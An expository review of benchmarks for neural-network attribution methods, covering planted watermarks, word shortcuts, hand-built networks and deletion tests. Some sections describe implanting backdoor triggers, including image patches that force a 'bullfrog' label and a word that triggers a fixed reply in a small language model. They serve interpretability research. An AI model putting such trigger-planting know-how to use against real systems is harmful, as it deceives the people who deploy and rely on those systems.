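Zhou and colleagues then raised *r* from 0.5 towards 1, so that the bird became informative again. At *r* = 1 a network can use the bird, the artifact or both, and no single share is correct. To get a range of reasonable shares, they calculated Shapley values for the network's accuracy, treating the bird and the artifact as two features. A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the artifact, at most *r* with only the bird, and 0.5 with neither. The artifact's value is therefore at least

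½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *r*)]

out of a total of 0.5, which is a share of at least 1.5 − *r*. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as *r* rose, as this calculation allows, but many other combinations of method and artifact gave shares outside the range. This is weaker evidence against the methods, because they divide up a network's output on one image and not its accuracy over many.

Even at *r* = 0.5, a correct map can give the watermark a share well below 1. Suppose a linear network's score is a watermark signal of +1 or −1 plus 0.01 times each of 90 background pixels, which are also +1 or −1. The background can move the score by at most 0.9, so the sign of the score always matches the watermark and the network is perfectly accurate. Relative to a baseline of zeros, removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all correctly give the watermark an attribution of size 1 and the background pixels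 a combined size of 0.9. The watermark's share is therefore only 53 per cent.

High accuracy shows which feature determines the label, but an attribution divides up the score, which can depend on many other features too. Small background effects may account for some of the shortfall that Zhou and colleagues measured. If so, the maps are more faithful than they seem, but no more useful for finding an artifact.

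### Where an absent watermark should show up

If a network labels an image negative because it has no watermark, the correct map should highlight where a watermark could have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the region as every pixel that any version of the artifact could change, and use the same region for both classes.

This matters most when both classes have an artifact. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network might label an image negative because its top edge is empty. A test that accepted only the bottom edge for negative images would then mark a correct map as wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks made this mistake. Some of those benchmarks also cut the animal out of the region that was supposed to matter, which left an animal-shaped hole in the background. The hole's outline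 reveals the animal, so a map that highlights the outline could be correct.

In the bird experiments, the methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. This makes sense for LIME, because covering part of an image can remove a watermark but can't add one. A doctor who asks why a network called an X-ray healthy may therefore get a worse map than one who asks why it found cancer.

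### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. They trained a network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and combines the words according to their weights. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions.

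The network was more than 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, got only 8.6 per cent of the attention. This is probably because the network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the weight on "beer" in "the beer" may be partly a weight on "the".

In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were decoys, all changed to the same randomly chosen article. When the useful articles came first, they got an average of 15.9 per cent of the attention over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although one network seemed to succeed, putting nearly all its attention on them. When the decoys came first, the useful articles got an average of 12.0 per cent and the decoys about 12.6 per cent.

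Rationale models did better. These have a selector that picks some words and a classifier that sees only those words, so the selection must include whatever the classifier uses. Without decoys, all but one of the models chose the articles almost perfectly. The exception tended to pick the first few words of every review, which included some articles. With decoys, the models still chose almost only articles, but some were decoys, which would mislead a reader about what the classifier used.

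Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They kept the original data and added 20 per cent more examples in which the planted words determined the label. The shortcut was either a single word, a word that counted only if another was present, or a pair of words whose order mattered. They also trained a control network on the original data alone. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the control was right half the time, while the networks trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

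The size of the gradient worked very well with BERT, a language model then in wide use. In seven of nine tests, at least 99 per cent of the top-ranked words were planted ones, and the lowest figure was 87 per cent. But with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, the figure was about 50 per cent in the six tests with two planted words, so the method was typically finding one of the two. In one set of comments, a reader would have had to check the top 26 words on average to find both.

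Gradient times input did the reverse, finding all the single-word shortcuts in the LSTM but only 29 to 59 per cent of the planted words in BERT. Integrated Gradients found 10 to 99 per cent of them in BERT, depending on the test, the baseline and whether it used the network's raw score or its probability.

The gradient's success on BERT depended on how the user reduced each word's gradients to one number. Each word has many gradients because BERT represents it as a long list of numbers. Averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel. For example, the gradients 3 and −3 average 0, although the square root of the sum of their squares is 4.2. Averaging found at most 46 per cent of the planted words, while taking the square root of the sum of squares gave the excellent results.

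These tests therefore support only a particular version of a method on a particular kind of network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try their chosen method on a network trained so that it must use a known artifact, before applying the method to the network they care about. The results for BERT and the LSTM suggest that the test network should be the same kind as the real one.

### The horse and the watermark

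The best-known watermark discovery was a source tag on some horse pictures, which was not planted by researchers. Nobody had noticed the tag in the collection of 9,963 photographs until Lapuschkin and colleagues saw it highlighted in layer-wise relevance propagation maps for the older of their two classifiers. The classifiers scored almost equally well at finding horses, 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100 on a standard measure, so comparing their scores would not have shown that one of them relied on the tag.

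The team also grouped the maps for each class by similarity and looked at what each group had in common. This revealed a flaw in the network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain strips that software had added to make the photographs square. Changing how the software filled these strips strongly affected the network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested by experiment whether the older classifier relied on the tag, but other researchers have drawn such conclusions from a map alone. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another network on the same collection, found that the map for a horse picture highlighted the watermark, and took this to confirm that the network relied on it. Clark and colleagues question this inference. Watermarks are bright and have sharp edges, so a method might highlight them whatever the network has learned.

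To test this, they took 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures and made three versions of the training data. In the class-linked version, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a translucent watermark. In the class-neutral version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and in the last version none did. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on new images of all three kinds. The scores below are the percentage of cat–dog pairs in which the network rates the dog as more dog-like, so guessing would score 50. On class-linked images, a network that used only the watermark would score 80.

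| Watermark in training | Class-linked test images | Class-neutral test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Class-neutral | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The class-linked networks relied on the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when it no longer indicated the class. The class-neutral networks did about equally well on all three sets.

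Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to every test image and computed attribution maps. Ignoring signs, they divided the average attribution of a watermark pixel by the average for all pixels in the image. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's share of the attribution equals its share of the image's area. These are the average ratios for dogs, with an edge filter, which doesn't use the network, for comparison.

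| Method | Class-linked in training | Class-neutral in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Relevance propagation, ε version | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ version | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

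The watermark covered 12 per cent of the image. Integrated Gradients assigned it about 22 per cent of the attribution in networks that relied on it, 20 per cent in networks that had learned it was uninformative, and 28 per cent in networks that had never seen it. Without the watermark, the same pixels got attribution roughly in proportion to their area.

Across the class-linked and class-neutral networks, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 61 to 70 per cent of the variation in these values. Whether the watermark had been linked to a class in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect how visually prominent something is and depend little on the model.

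They found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Most methods gave more attribution to the lightness values when a picture was brighter, whether or not brightness had indicated the class in training.

### Whether the maps really ignore the model

The figure of 2 to 3 per cent understates the effect of training because the calculation includes test images without the watermark, where training could hardly affect the watermark's attribution. For watermarked dogs alone, the class link would explain about 12 per cent of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 21 per cent for the αβ version of relevance propagation, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors. These effects are still modest, and a person looking at one map could not use them to tell which kind of network produced it.

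Some of the attribution may also accurately reflect what the networks compute. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images but 84.7 when most dogs and few cats had one, so the watermark must have changed their outputs. The score fell most when the watermark was mainly on dogs, which suggests that the watermark pushed outputs towards "cat" on average. An accurate attribution map should therefore give the watermark some credit, even though it carried no information about the animal. This may be why the watermark got the most attribution from these networks.

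The class-neutral networks are harder to explain this way, because watermarks barely affected their scores. But an image region can have no overall effect even when its individual pixels do. Suppose a network's output includes *w*₁ − *w*₂, and the watermark changes both pixels from 0 to 1. The output stays the same, yet Integrated Gradients correctly gives the pixels +1 and −1. Clark and colleagues ignored signs, so their measure would count these as 2 rather than 0. A network might well contain such terms if it used some watermark pixels as suppressors to recover the picture underneath.

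A more direct test would compare how much each network's score changes when the watermark appears with the signed sum of the watermark's attributions. If the two matched, the attributions would be faithful even where the watermark was uninformative.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an inverted colour code, so that 0 meant white instead of black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the attribution of its pixels instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the class-linked and class-neutral networks.

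They take this as evidence that these methods respond to raw pixel values. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, the baseline is a simpler explanation. It was an input of zeros, which is a black image under the usual code and a white one under the inverted code. A white baseline hides pale pixels just as a black one hides dark pixels, so the attributions changed because the image was being compared with a different baseline. Most people looking at a map would not know this, so the result is still a good reason to distrust maps made with default settings.

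The horse pictures are some evidence against the claim that attributions are largely independent of the model. Only the map for the classifier that relied on the tag highlighted it. If visual prominence were all that mattered, both maps should have done so. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of relevance propagation for the two classifiers, which may account for some of the difference.

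*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a seemingly more encouraging result. The experiment added a coloured patch to between 0 and 100 per cent of the dog pictures in a training set, and the paper's method highlighted the patch more as the percentage rose. However, the method looks for influential regions in the training images, not in the input, so the increase may be partly because more of the training images contained the patch.

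The study by Clark and colleagues is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't show that a network learned to associate the watermark with a class. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent what the output depends on. The study covers only small convolutional networks and doesn't include occlusion.

### Implanted triggers

An implanted trigger, or trojan, avoids some of this uncertainty because its effect on the output is easy to measure. An experimenter adds a small patch to a few training images and changes their labels to a chosen wrong one, and the network learns to return that label whenever the patch appears. *What Do You See?* (2020) uses the location of such a patch as the correct answer for attribution maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a translucent watermark as the trigger to keep the altered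 images similar to ordinary ones.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted triggers, including four image patches, in networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each patch, they altered one training image in 3,000. They varied the patch's colours and position and blurred its edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to respond to sharp edges. The smiley-face patch made one network label photographs "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time, and the other three patches worked at least 92 per cent of the time.

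One experiment tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images with patches and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. The gradient, LIME and sampled Shapley values did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

This is a serious failure, because the patch did change the output. But the measure is strict. The patch covers about 8 per cent of the image. If a network responded to only a quarter of the patch, such as the smiley's mouth, a perfect map of that quarter would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the whole patch. Two of the patches were also each meant to work on only one kind of object. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, so the output depended on the wallet as well as the star.

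Occlusion may have had an advantage because it covers blocks of pixels and the triggers were square patches. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large features and sets of features. They also point out that any attribution method needs an image that contains the trigger, and an engineer who has such an image can already see the network misclassify it. An attribution map could still help show which part of the image was responsible.

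### Features that an accurate network can ignore

All these experiments assume that an accurate network uses the features planted in its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, challenge this assumption with a network trained on just two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left. The other had a circle in the centre and another circle near the lower right. Both shapes in each image indicated the class, and the network reached 100 per cent accuracy.

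They then showed the network the shapes separately. It was still 100 per cent accurate with only the shapes near the edge, but its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, with only the central shapes. They concluded that the network had completely ignored the central shapes. A benchmark that counted both shapes as the correct answer would have penalised a map for correctly leaving out the centre.

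The experiment shows that the network didn't need the central shapes, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect. Suppose an edge shape adds 1 to the score for a circle and −1 for a rectangle, a central shape adds 0.2 or −0.2, and the network always adds 0.5. It outputs "circle" if the total is positive. This network classifies both full images correctly, and both edge shapes on their own. With only the central shape, the score is 0.7 for a circle and 0.3 for a rectangle, so the shape changes the score, but the network outputs "circle" both times and is right half the time.

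The objection affects the trigger test more than the design of Zhou and colleagues, because the trigger test compares each map with the whole patch. Zhou and colleagues measure how much attribution falls anywhere inside the artifact's region, so a map could still get a full share if the network used only one letter of the watermark.

With the two-word shortcuts, too, an LSTM might have learned to use the word that indicates the label and ignore the word that is supposed to activate it. It would still be right on every test text with the shortcut, because both words are always there. Bastings and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding one of the words alone to some training texts without changing the labels, but their accuracy checks wouldn't show whether that had worked. When the gradient found only one of the two planted words, it may have missed a word that the LSTM used or correctly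 left out one that the LSTM ignored.

Assigning labels at random can ensure that only the planted feature predicts them, but it can't determine which parts of that feature a network will use. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand instead of training it.

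## Experiments that build the feature or the network by hand

Researchers can get a known answer from the network itself instead of from its training data, either by building an image whose effect on a trained network is known or by writing the network themselves.

### Patches optimised for a known effect

Khakzar and colleagues start with an image of random noise and a network trained on ordinary photographs. They freeze the network's weights and repeatedly adjust the pixels in a small patch of the image until the network's scores meet their requirements.

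For their test of null features, they put two patches on the noise. Patch A raises the score for class *a*. Patch N raises the score for another class, *b*, and should leave the score for *a* alone. Let *a*(*S*) be the score for class *a* when the patches in *S* are present. The optimisation of N minimises

(loss for class *b*) + [*a*(A, N) − *a*(A)]² + [*a*(N) − *a*(neither)]²

The loss for class *b* makes N a pattern the network recognises. The squared terms penalise any change N makes to the score for *a*, both with and without patch A. If both terms reach zero, N is a null feature for class *a*, so an attribution for that class should assign it zero.

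Another test uses two patches, one for each of two classes, with penalties that stop either patch from changing the other class's score when both are present. The map should move from one patch to the other when the class being explained changes. A variant has only one patch, which raises the score for class *a* and leaves the score for class *b* unchanged, so the map for *b* should not highlight it. The last test recreates the problem of OR with two patches, each of which must produce the same score alone as both produce together. Khakzar and colleagues expect a method to credit the two patches equally.

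The score for the two-class test measures how much the maps for the two classes overlap inside the patches. It is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The scores for the one-patch and either-patch tests are correlations across images. Lower is better in every column below except the last.

| Method | Null patch | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes | Either patch enough |
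|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.68 |

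FullGrad combines gradients from every layer, and DeepSHAP quickly approximates Shapley values. The information bottleneck method adds noise inside the network and keeps the regions the prediction depends on. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the score.

Khakzar and colleagues define the null score as the null patch's share of the total attribution. By that definition, FullGrad's score of 1.00 would mean that it attributed nothing to the useful patch. The scores make more sense as the null patch's attribution divided by the useful patch's, in which case FullGrad and DeepSHAP treated the two patches alike.

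Grad-CAM, the information bottleneck and extremal perturbation did best on the null-patch and two-class tests, but only Grad-CAM clearly passed when the image contained a single patch. Guided Backpropagation scored highest when either patch was enough, but probably not because it divides attribution fairly. It also highlighted the null patch, so it may spread attribution over everything visible. Extremal perturbation tended to pick one patch, which is correct for a method that searches for a region that preserves the score, since one patch is enough.

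Correlation is also a poor measure of equal credit, because a method that always gave the first patch nine times as much credit as the second would still score 1.

### What a null patch guarantees

The optimisation tests patch N only when it is fully present or replaced by noise. Suppose the patch adds *t* − *t*² to the score for class *a* as we fade it in from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. This contribution is zero at both ends, so the patch meets the definition of a null patch. But the slope at *t* = 1 is −1, so weakening the patch slightly would raise the score. Some of the attribution that the gradient gives to null patches may therefore accurately measure the slope.

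DeepSHAP's result is harder to justify, because the exact Shapley value of a null patch is zero if each patch counts as one feature and noise is the baseline. The result must therefore come from DeepSHAP's approximation, a different baseline, or imperfect optimisation of the patches.

Zhang and colleagues raise two further objections. The generated images are unlike the photographs the network was trained on, and nobody knows which parts of a generated patch affect the score or how. So even if the effect of the whole patch is known, there is no correct map of its pixels' effects.

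### Cutting the connection between image and output

Disconnecting part of an image from the output is an easier way to guarantee that the part has no effect. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid. In an existing test, the whole grid goes through the network, and an attribution map for the class in the top-left photograph should highlight only that photograph. But if that photograph shows a dog and another shows a similar breed, the network may actually be using both.

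In the stricter setting, DiFull, the network processes each of the four photographs separately and produces a separate output for each. The other three photographs can't influence the top-left output, so any attribution they receive for it is wrong under any definition of importance. The bottom-right photograph belongs to the same class as the top-left one, to test whether a method wrongly gives it attribution.

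Grad-CAM did best overall on the generated patches, but it made a clear error here by highlighting both dogs. It applies a feature map's weight wherever the filter responded, so it can't distinguish a dog that affected the output from one that didn't. RISE, which covers the image with random masks and averages the resulting scores, worked well for about half the images and gave noisy maps for the rest.

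Occlusion and the gradient methods did very well on DiFull. So did Guided Backpropagation, although its maps barely depend on the network's weights. Methods that work backwards along a network's connections automatically give zero where there is no connection, so their passing DiFull shows little more than that they follow the connections. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't measure how well a method distributes attribution within the correct photograph.

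They also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid came from the layer at which people apply it. Grad-CAM usually starts from the last feature maps and explains only the end of the network, while gradient methods usually go back to the pixels. When Integrated Gradients and gradient times input started from the same late layer, they located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. This difference in layers may also have helped Grad-CAM with the generated patches.

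### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of their main network so that it identifies which of four colours covers the most pixels. Each test image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background, with about half the pixels in each patch switched back to grey at random.

The network has to recognise exact colours using only the simple operations available to an ordinary network. Write *r*(*z*) for the larger of *z* and 0. For whole numbers, the function

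*G*ᵢ(*x*) = *r*(*r*(*x* − *i*) − *r*(*x* − *i* − 1))

is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. Then *r*(*G*₄(*x*) − *G*₅(*x*)) is 1 only when *x* is 5, because 5 is greater than 4 but not greater than 5. A colour is a set of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The network runs a detector like this for each number, adds up the three results, subtracts 2 and sets negative totals to zero. This gives 1 if all three numbers match and 0 if any of them doesn't. Later layers count the matches for each colour, and the last step turns the counts into probabilities.

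Every orange pixel adds 1 to the orange count, wherever it is, so all orange pixels are equally relevant by construction. Zhang and colleagues set the correct attribution at 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other three colours, and 0 for the background.

A second network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with 1,227,594 in ResNet-8, a small standard image classifier.

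The colour network can also imitate the erratic response of trained networks to unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels switch on for any pixel that is neither a target colour nor the background grey, and random connections feed them into the counting layers. Black counts as unfamiliar, although it looks almost the same as the dark grey.

### How each family of methods did

Zhang and colleagues scale each map so that its largest value is 1, then calculate two numbers. Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the average attribution of a relevant pixel. A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two is at least 0.5. A map that highlights all the relevant pixels and nothing else can still fail if it is uneven. For example, if one of 100 relevant pixels received ten times as much attribution as each of the others, recall would be only 0.11.

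DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels in the colour network but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. It passed only when the signs were ignored. Some of the mixed signs may come from its use of black as the baseline, because the network's random response to black varies with position.

Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed with a grey baseline and failed with a black one. With the black baseline, Integrated Gradients scattered attribution over the background. This counted as a mistake, but replacing a grey pixel with a black one does change this network's output, so the map may have accurately shown the effect of turning pixels black.

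LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into segments. It failed with one standard method, passed with another, and did best with Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. Grad-CAM and the information bottleneck can't show negative contributions, so Zhang and colleagues judged them only on the winning colour. They also blurred the correct map to match the two methods' coarse output, and with these adjustments both passed.

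Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation were almost perfect on nearly every image for the pixel counter, where black is the true background. The information bottleneck ranked second of eight methods on the colour network, but on the pixel counter it ranked below every other method and beat only random and constant maps.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these tests that one network on which a method fails is enough to refute the claim that it works for any network of that kind, but that a pass on one network doesn't establish the claim. The information bottleneck's change of rank illustrates why a pass isn't enough.

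A failure matters more in practice the more closely the hand-built network resembles real ones. Its layers are conventional, but its output probably changes more abruptly than that of most networks trained on photographs. On the straight line from the grey background to the orange (255, 127, 0), the orange detector outputs zero until the last 1/362 of the way. At most one of the points that Integrated Gradients usually samples would fall in that stretch.

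### Where the correct answer is a convention

The orange pixels are interchangeable in the colour network, but the network doesn't determine the values 1 and −1. If the four colours cover 100, 98, 50 and 10 pixels, removing one pixel of the second colour raises the winning colour's probability from 0.88 to 0.95, while removing one pixel of the third colour changes it by less than 10⁻²⁰. If the output is instead the winning colour's count, removing either pixel has no effect. The correct map gives both pixels −1 because its designers chose to treat the colours evenly.

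The pixel counter has a similar problem. It outputs 0 for an image with 90 white pixels, the same as for an all-black image, so a method that satisfies completeness and symmetry and gives nothing to black pixels must give each white pixel zero. But removing one white pixel changes the output from 0 to 29, and the official answer is still 1 for every white pixel.

### Scoring by removal when inputs look unfamiliar

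Researchers often evaluate attribution maps by removing pixels and measuring how the output changes. In the deletion test, they blacken pixels in order of attribution and measure how quickly the output falls. In the insertion test, they add pixels back to a black image. Sensitivity-N tests whether the summed attributions of randomly chosen pixels match the change in output when those pixels are removed.

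Zhang and colleagues measured how well the rankings of eight methods under these tests correlated with the rankings from their known answer. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order.

| Colour network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic response to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| No response to unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

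With the erratic response, the insertion test's ranking had almost no relation to the known answer. The experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs can spoil removal-based scores, but not how badly they do so in practice, because the designers chose how the network would respond to black. Even without unfamiliarity, the correlation for insertion was only 0.42, so unfamiliarity isn't the only problem. With only eight methods ranked, a few changes of place can change these correlations considerably.

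### Small networks with one behaviour each

A unit test checks one small piece of a program's behaviour. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution methods, using small hand-built networks that are each designed around a single behaviour, such as adding features or letting one feature cancel another. All the methods tested did well on a plain weighted sum, but their results differed once features interacted.

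The most useful result came from a test whose right answer doesn't depend on how credit is divided. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they don't change the probabilities and should get zero attribution. A popular software library's version of DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, gave these features large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero.

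Their tests of interacting features depend much more on convention. Suppose the output is *x* when a switch *c* is 0 and 3*x* when it is 1, the input is *x* = 1, *c* = 1, and the baseline is all zeros. Turning the switch off would cut the output from 3 to 1. But the tests count 3 for *x* and 0 for the switch as the correct attribution, because they measure the switch's effect after *x* has been set to 0. Shapley values would assign 2 to *x* and 1 to the switch. On the hand-built networks of this type, Integrated Gradients had no error, while sampled Shapley values had an average squared error of 0.073, at least partly because they credited the switch.

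For features that cancel, Lee and colleagues measure effects in the opposite order from the one used for the switch. Suppose the output is *x* when *c* is 0, and 0 when *c* is 1. At *x* = 1, *c* = 1, the official answer is 1 for *x* and −1 for *c*, because it measures the effect of *x* with *c* absent. They report that gradient methods give both features zero, and count this as a failure. Under the order used for the switch, zero for both would be correct. Their order may suit users better, since it reveals the cancellation, but the network doesn't determine which order to use.

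An earlier study, *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020), has the same difficulty with redundant features. Hao set the weights of several LSTMs by hand. One task was to detect certain pairs of letters in order, such as an *a* followed at any distance by a *b*. For the input *aacb*, Hao expected both *a*s and the *b* to be highlighted, and all five methods tested produced some maps that broke such expectations. Highlighting the *c* is clearly a mistake, because it doesn't help form any of the pairs. Missing an *a* is less clearly a mistake, because the sequence still contains the pair when either *a* is deleted.

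### Benchmarks that disagree about the right answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, built a synthetic benchmark by training networks on silhouettes of computer-drawn birds. They defined the correct importance of a part, such as the beak, as the drop in the network's score when that part is removed. This works even for an inaccurate network, because the definition is based on the network's own behaviour. The bird collection they started from includes training images of birds with missing parts, which makes such removals less unfamiliar to the network.

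None of the six methods tested on silhouettes produced a map close to the correct one. The best scored 0.38 on a measure of similarity to the correct map, where 1 is perfect. LIME scored lowest, at 0.29, but did best on another measure, which tests whether relevant pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. It usually separated the bird from the background but didn't divide the credit correctly among the parts.

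On tables of numbers, the gradient had a similarity of 0.98 to the correct importances, against 0.56 to 0.78 for the other methods. The test's definition of correct importance nearly guaranteed this result. Each of the three features could take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and its correct importance was the change in output when it dropped by one step. For a smooth network, that is about 0.01 times the gradient. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP compared the input with a baseline of zeros, so they did not measure the effect of a one-step drop.

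The benchmarks contradict each other when either of two features is enough to produce the output. Khakzar and colleagues want equal credit for both features, as do Lee and colleagues in their test of OR. The removal rule of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would give both features zero. A method can't satisfy all three benchmarks, so its rank depends partly on how the benchmark's designers defined importance.

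### Transformers with known programs

Zhang and colleagues did not build a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Training one on data that follow a known rule is a poor substitute. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which each occurrence of the word "perfect" was worth 1.5 points. On texts that only repeated the word, KernelSHAP assigned each occurrence about 1.5 for a simple fully connected network. For two transformers, BERT and GPT-2, it assigned more than 1.5 in short texts and less in long ones.

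KernelSHAP satisfies completeness, so its average attribution per word is the change in output from the baseline divided by the number of words. If that average isn't 1.5, the network's own outputs don't follow the rule. The paper presents a deviation from 1.5 as a failure of the explanation method, but KernelSHAP's attributions may be correct for the transformers.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, one trained more aggressively than the other, and both responded to the word every time. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00 for identifying the trigger in the more aggressively trained version, but only 0.08 in the other. Integrated Gradients scored close to zero on both. So even when a trigger works every time, we can't infer from that how much the output also depends on the other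 words.

Programming the weights would remove this uncertainty. *Tracr* (2023) describes software that converts short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, though it can't produce anything like a full language model. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 transformers that are trained to follow such programs and look more like ordinary networks than Tracr's do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes 121 programs written by GPT-4 and a way to convert programmed transformers into ones whose weights resemble those of trained networks.

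All this work is mainly about finding circuits, the internal components that carry out a computation, rather than identifying which inputs an output depends on. *InterpBench*, for example, found that a leading circuit-finding method was no better than a version of Integrated Gradients applied to a network's internal connections.

The same transformers could test input attribution, but only some of their programs have a definite correct answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses programs that reverse or sort lists of up to six items. When a transformer reverses a list of exactly six items, its first output depends only on the last item, so the other five should get zero attribution. When it sorts the list from smallest to largest, its first output is the smallest item, which is the min function again, so there is no unique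 way to divide credit among the items.

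## Tests on ordinary networks, by removing inputs or scrambling weights

Ordinary trained networks have no planted watermark or hand-set weights to check attributions against, so researchers mainly use two other tests. They remove input features in order of attribution and measure how the output changes, or they replace the network's weights with random numbers and check whether the attributions change.

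### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests, which researchers still use. Deletion removes an image's pixels in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and insertion restores them in the same order. Both tests record the network's probability for its original answer after each step. In *RISE*, insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image instead of a black image. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The area under each probability curve, which is its average height, summarizes the result.

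Suppose an image has four patches. The ears add 0.5 to the probability of "cat", the whiskers add 0.3, the tail adds 0.1, and the wall behind adds nothing, so the whole image scores 0.9. Here are the results for a correct ranking of the patches and for the same ranking reversed.

| Ranking | Score after each deletion | Average | Score after each insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, whiskers, tail, wall | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.775 |
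| Wall, tail, whiskers, ears | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.35 |

Some researchers subtract the deletion average from the insertion average, which gives 0.65 for the correct ranking and −0.20 for the reversed one.

Petsiuk and colleagues designed these tests as an alternative to comparing maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. That comparison can lower a map's score for correctly highlighting the road under a car. Removal tests can also show that a network's answer depends on the pixels a map highlights. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an image from the RISE paper in which hiding about 4 per cent of the pixels, selected using the map, changed the network's answer.

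The curves use only the order of the features, so they can't test whether a map divides the credit in the right proportions. Attributions of 100, 2, 1 and 0 for the four patches would score the same as 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

Redundant features cause more trouble. Suppose the ears or the whiskers alone are enough for a score of 0.9, as in the OR example, and no other feature affects it. Whichever we delete first looks useless, because the score falls only when we delete the other. A map that ranks both at the top has a deletion average of 0.225, and a map that ranks the whiskers last has one of 0.675. But both maps have an insertion average of 0.9, so the insertion test can't detect that the second map ranks the whiskers too low.

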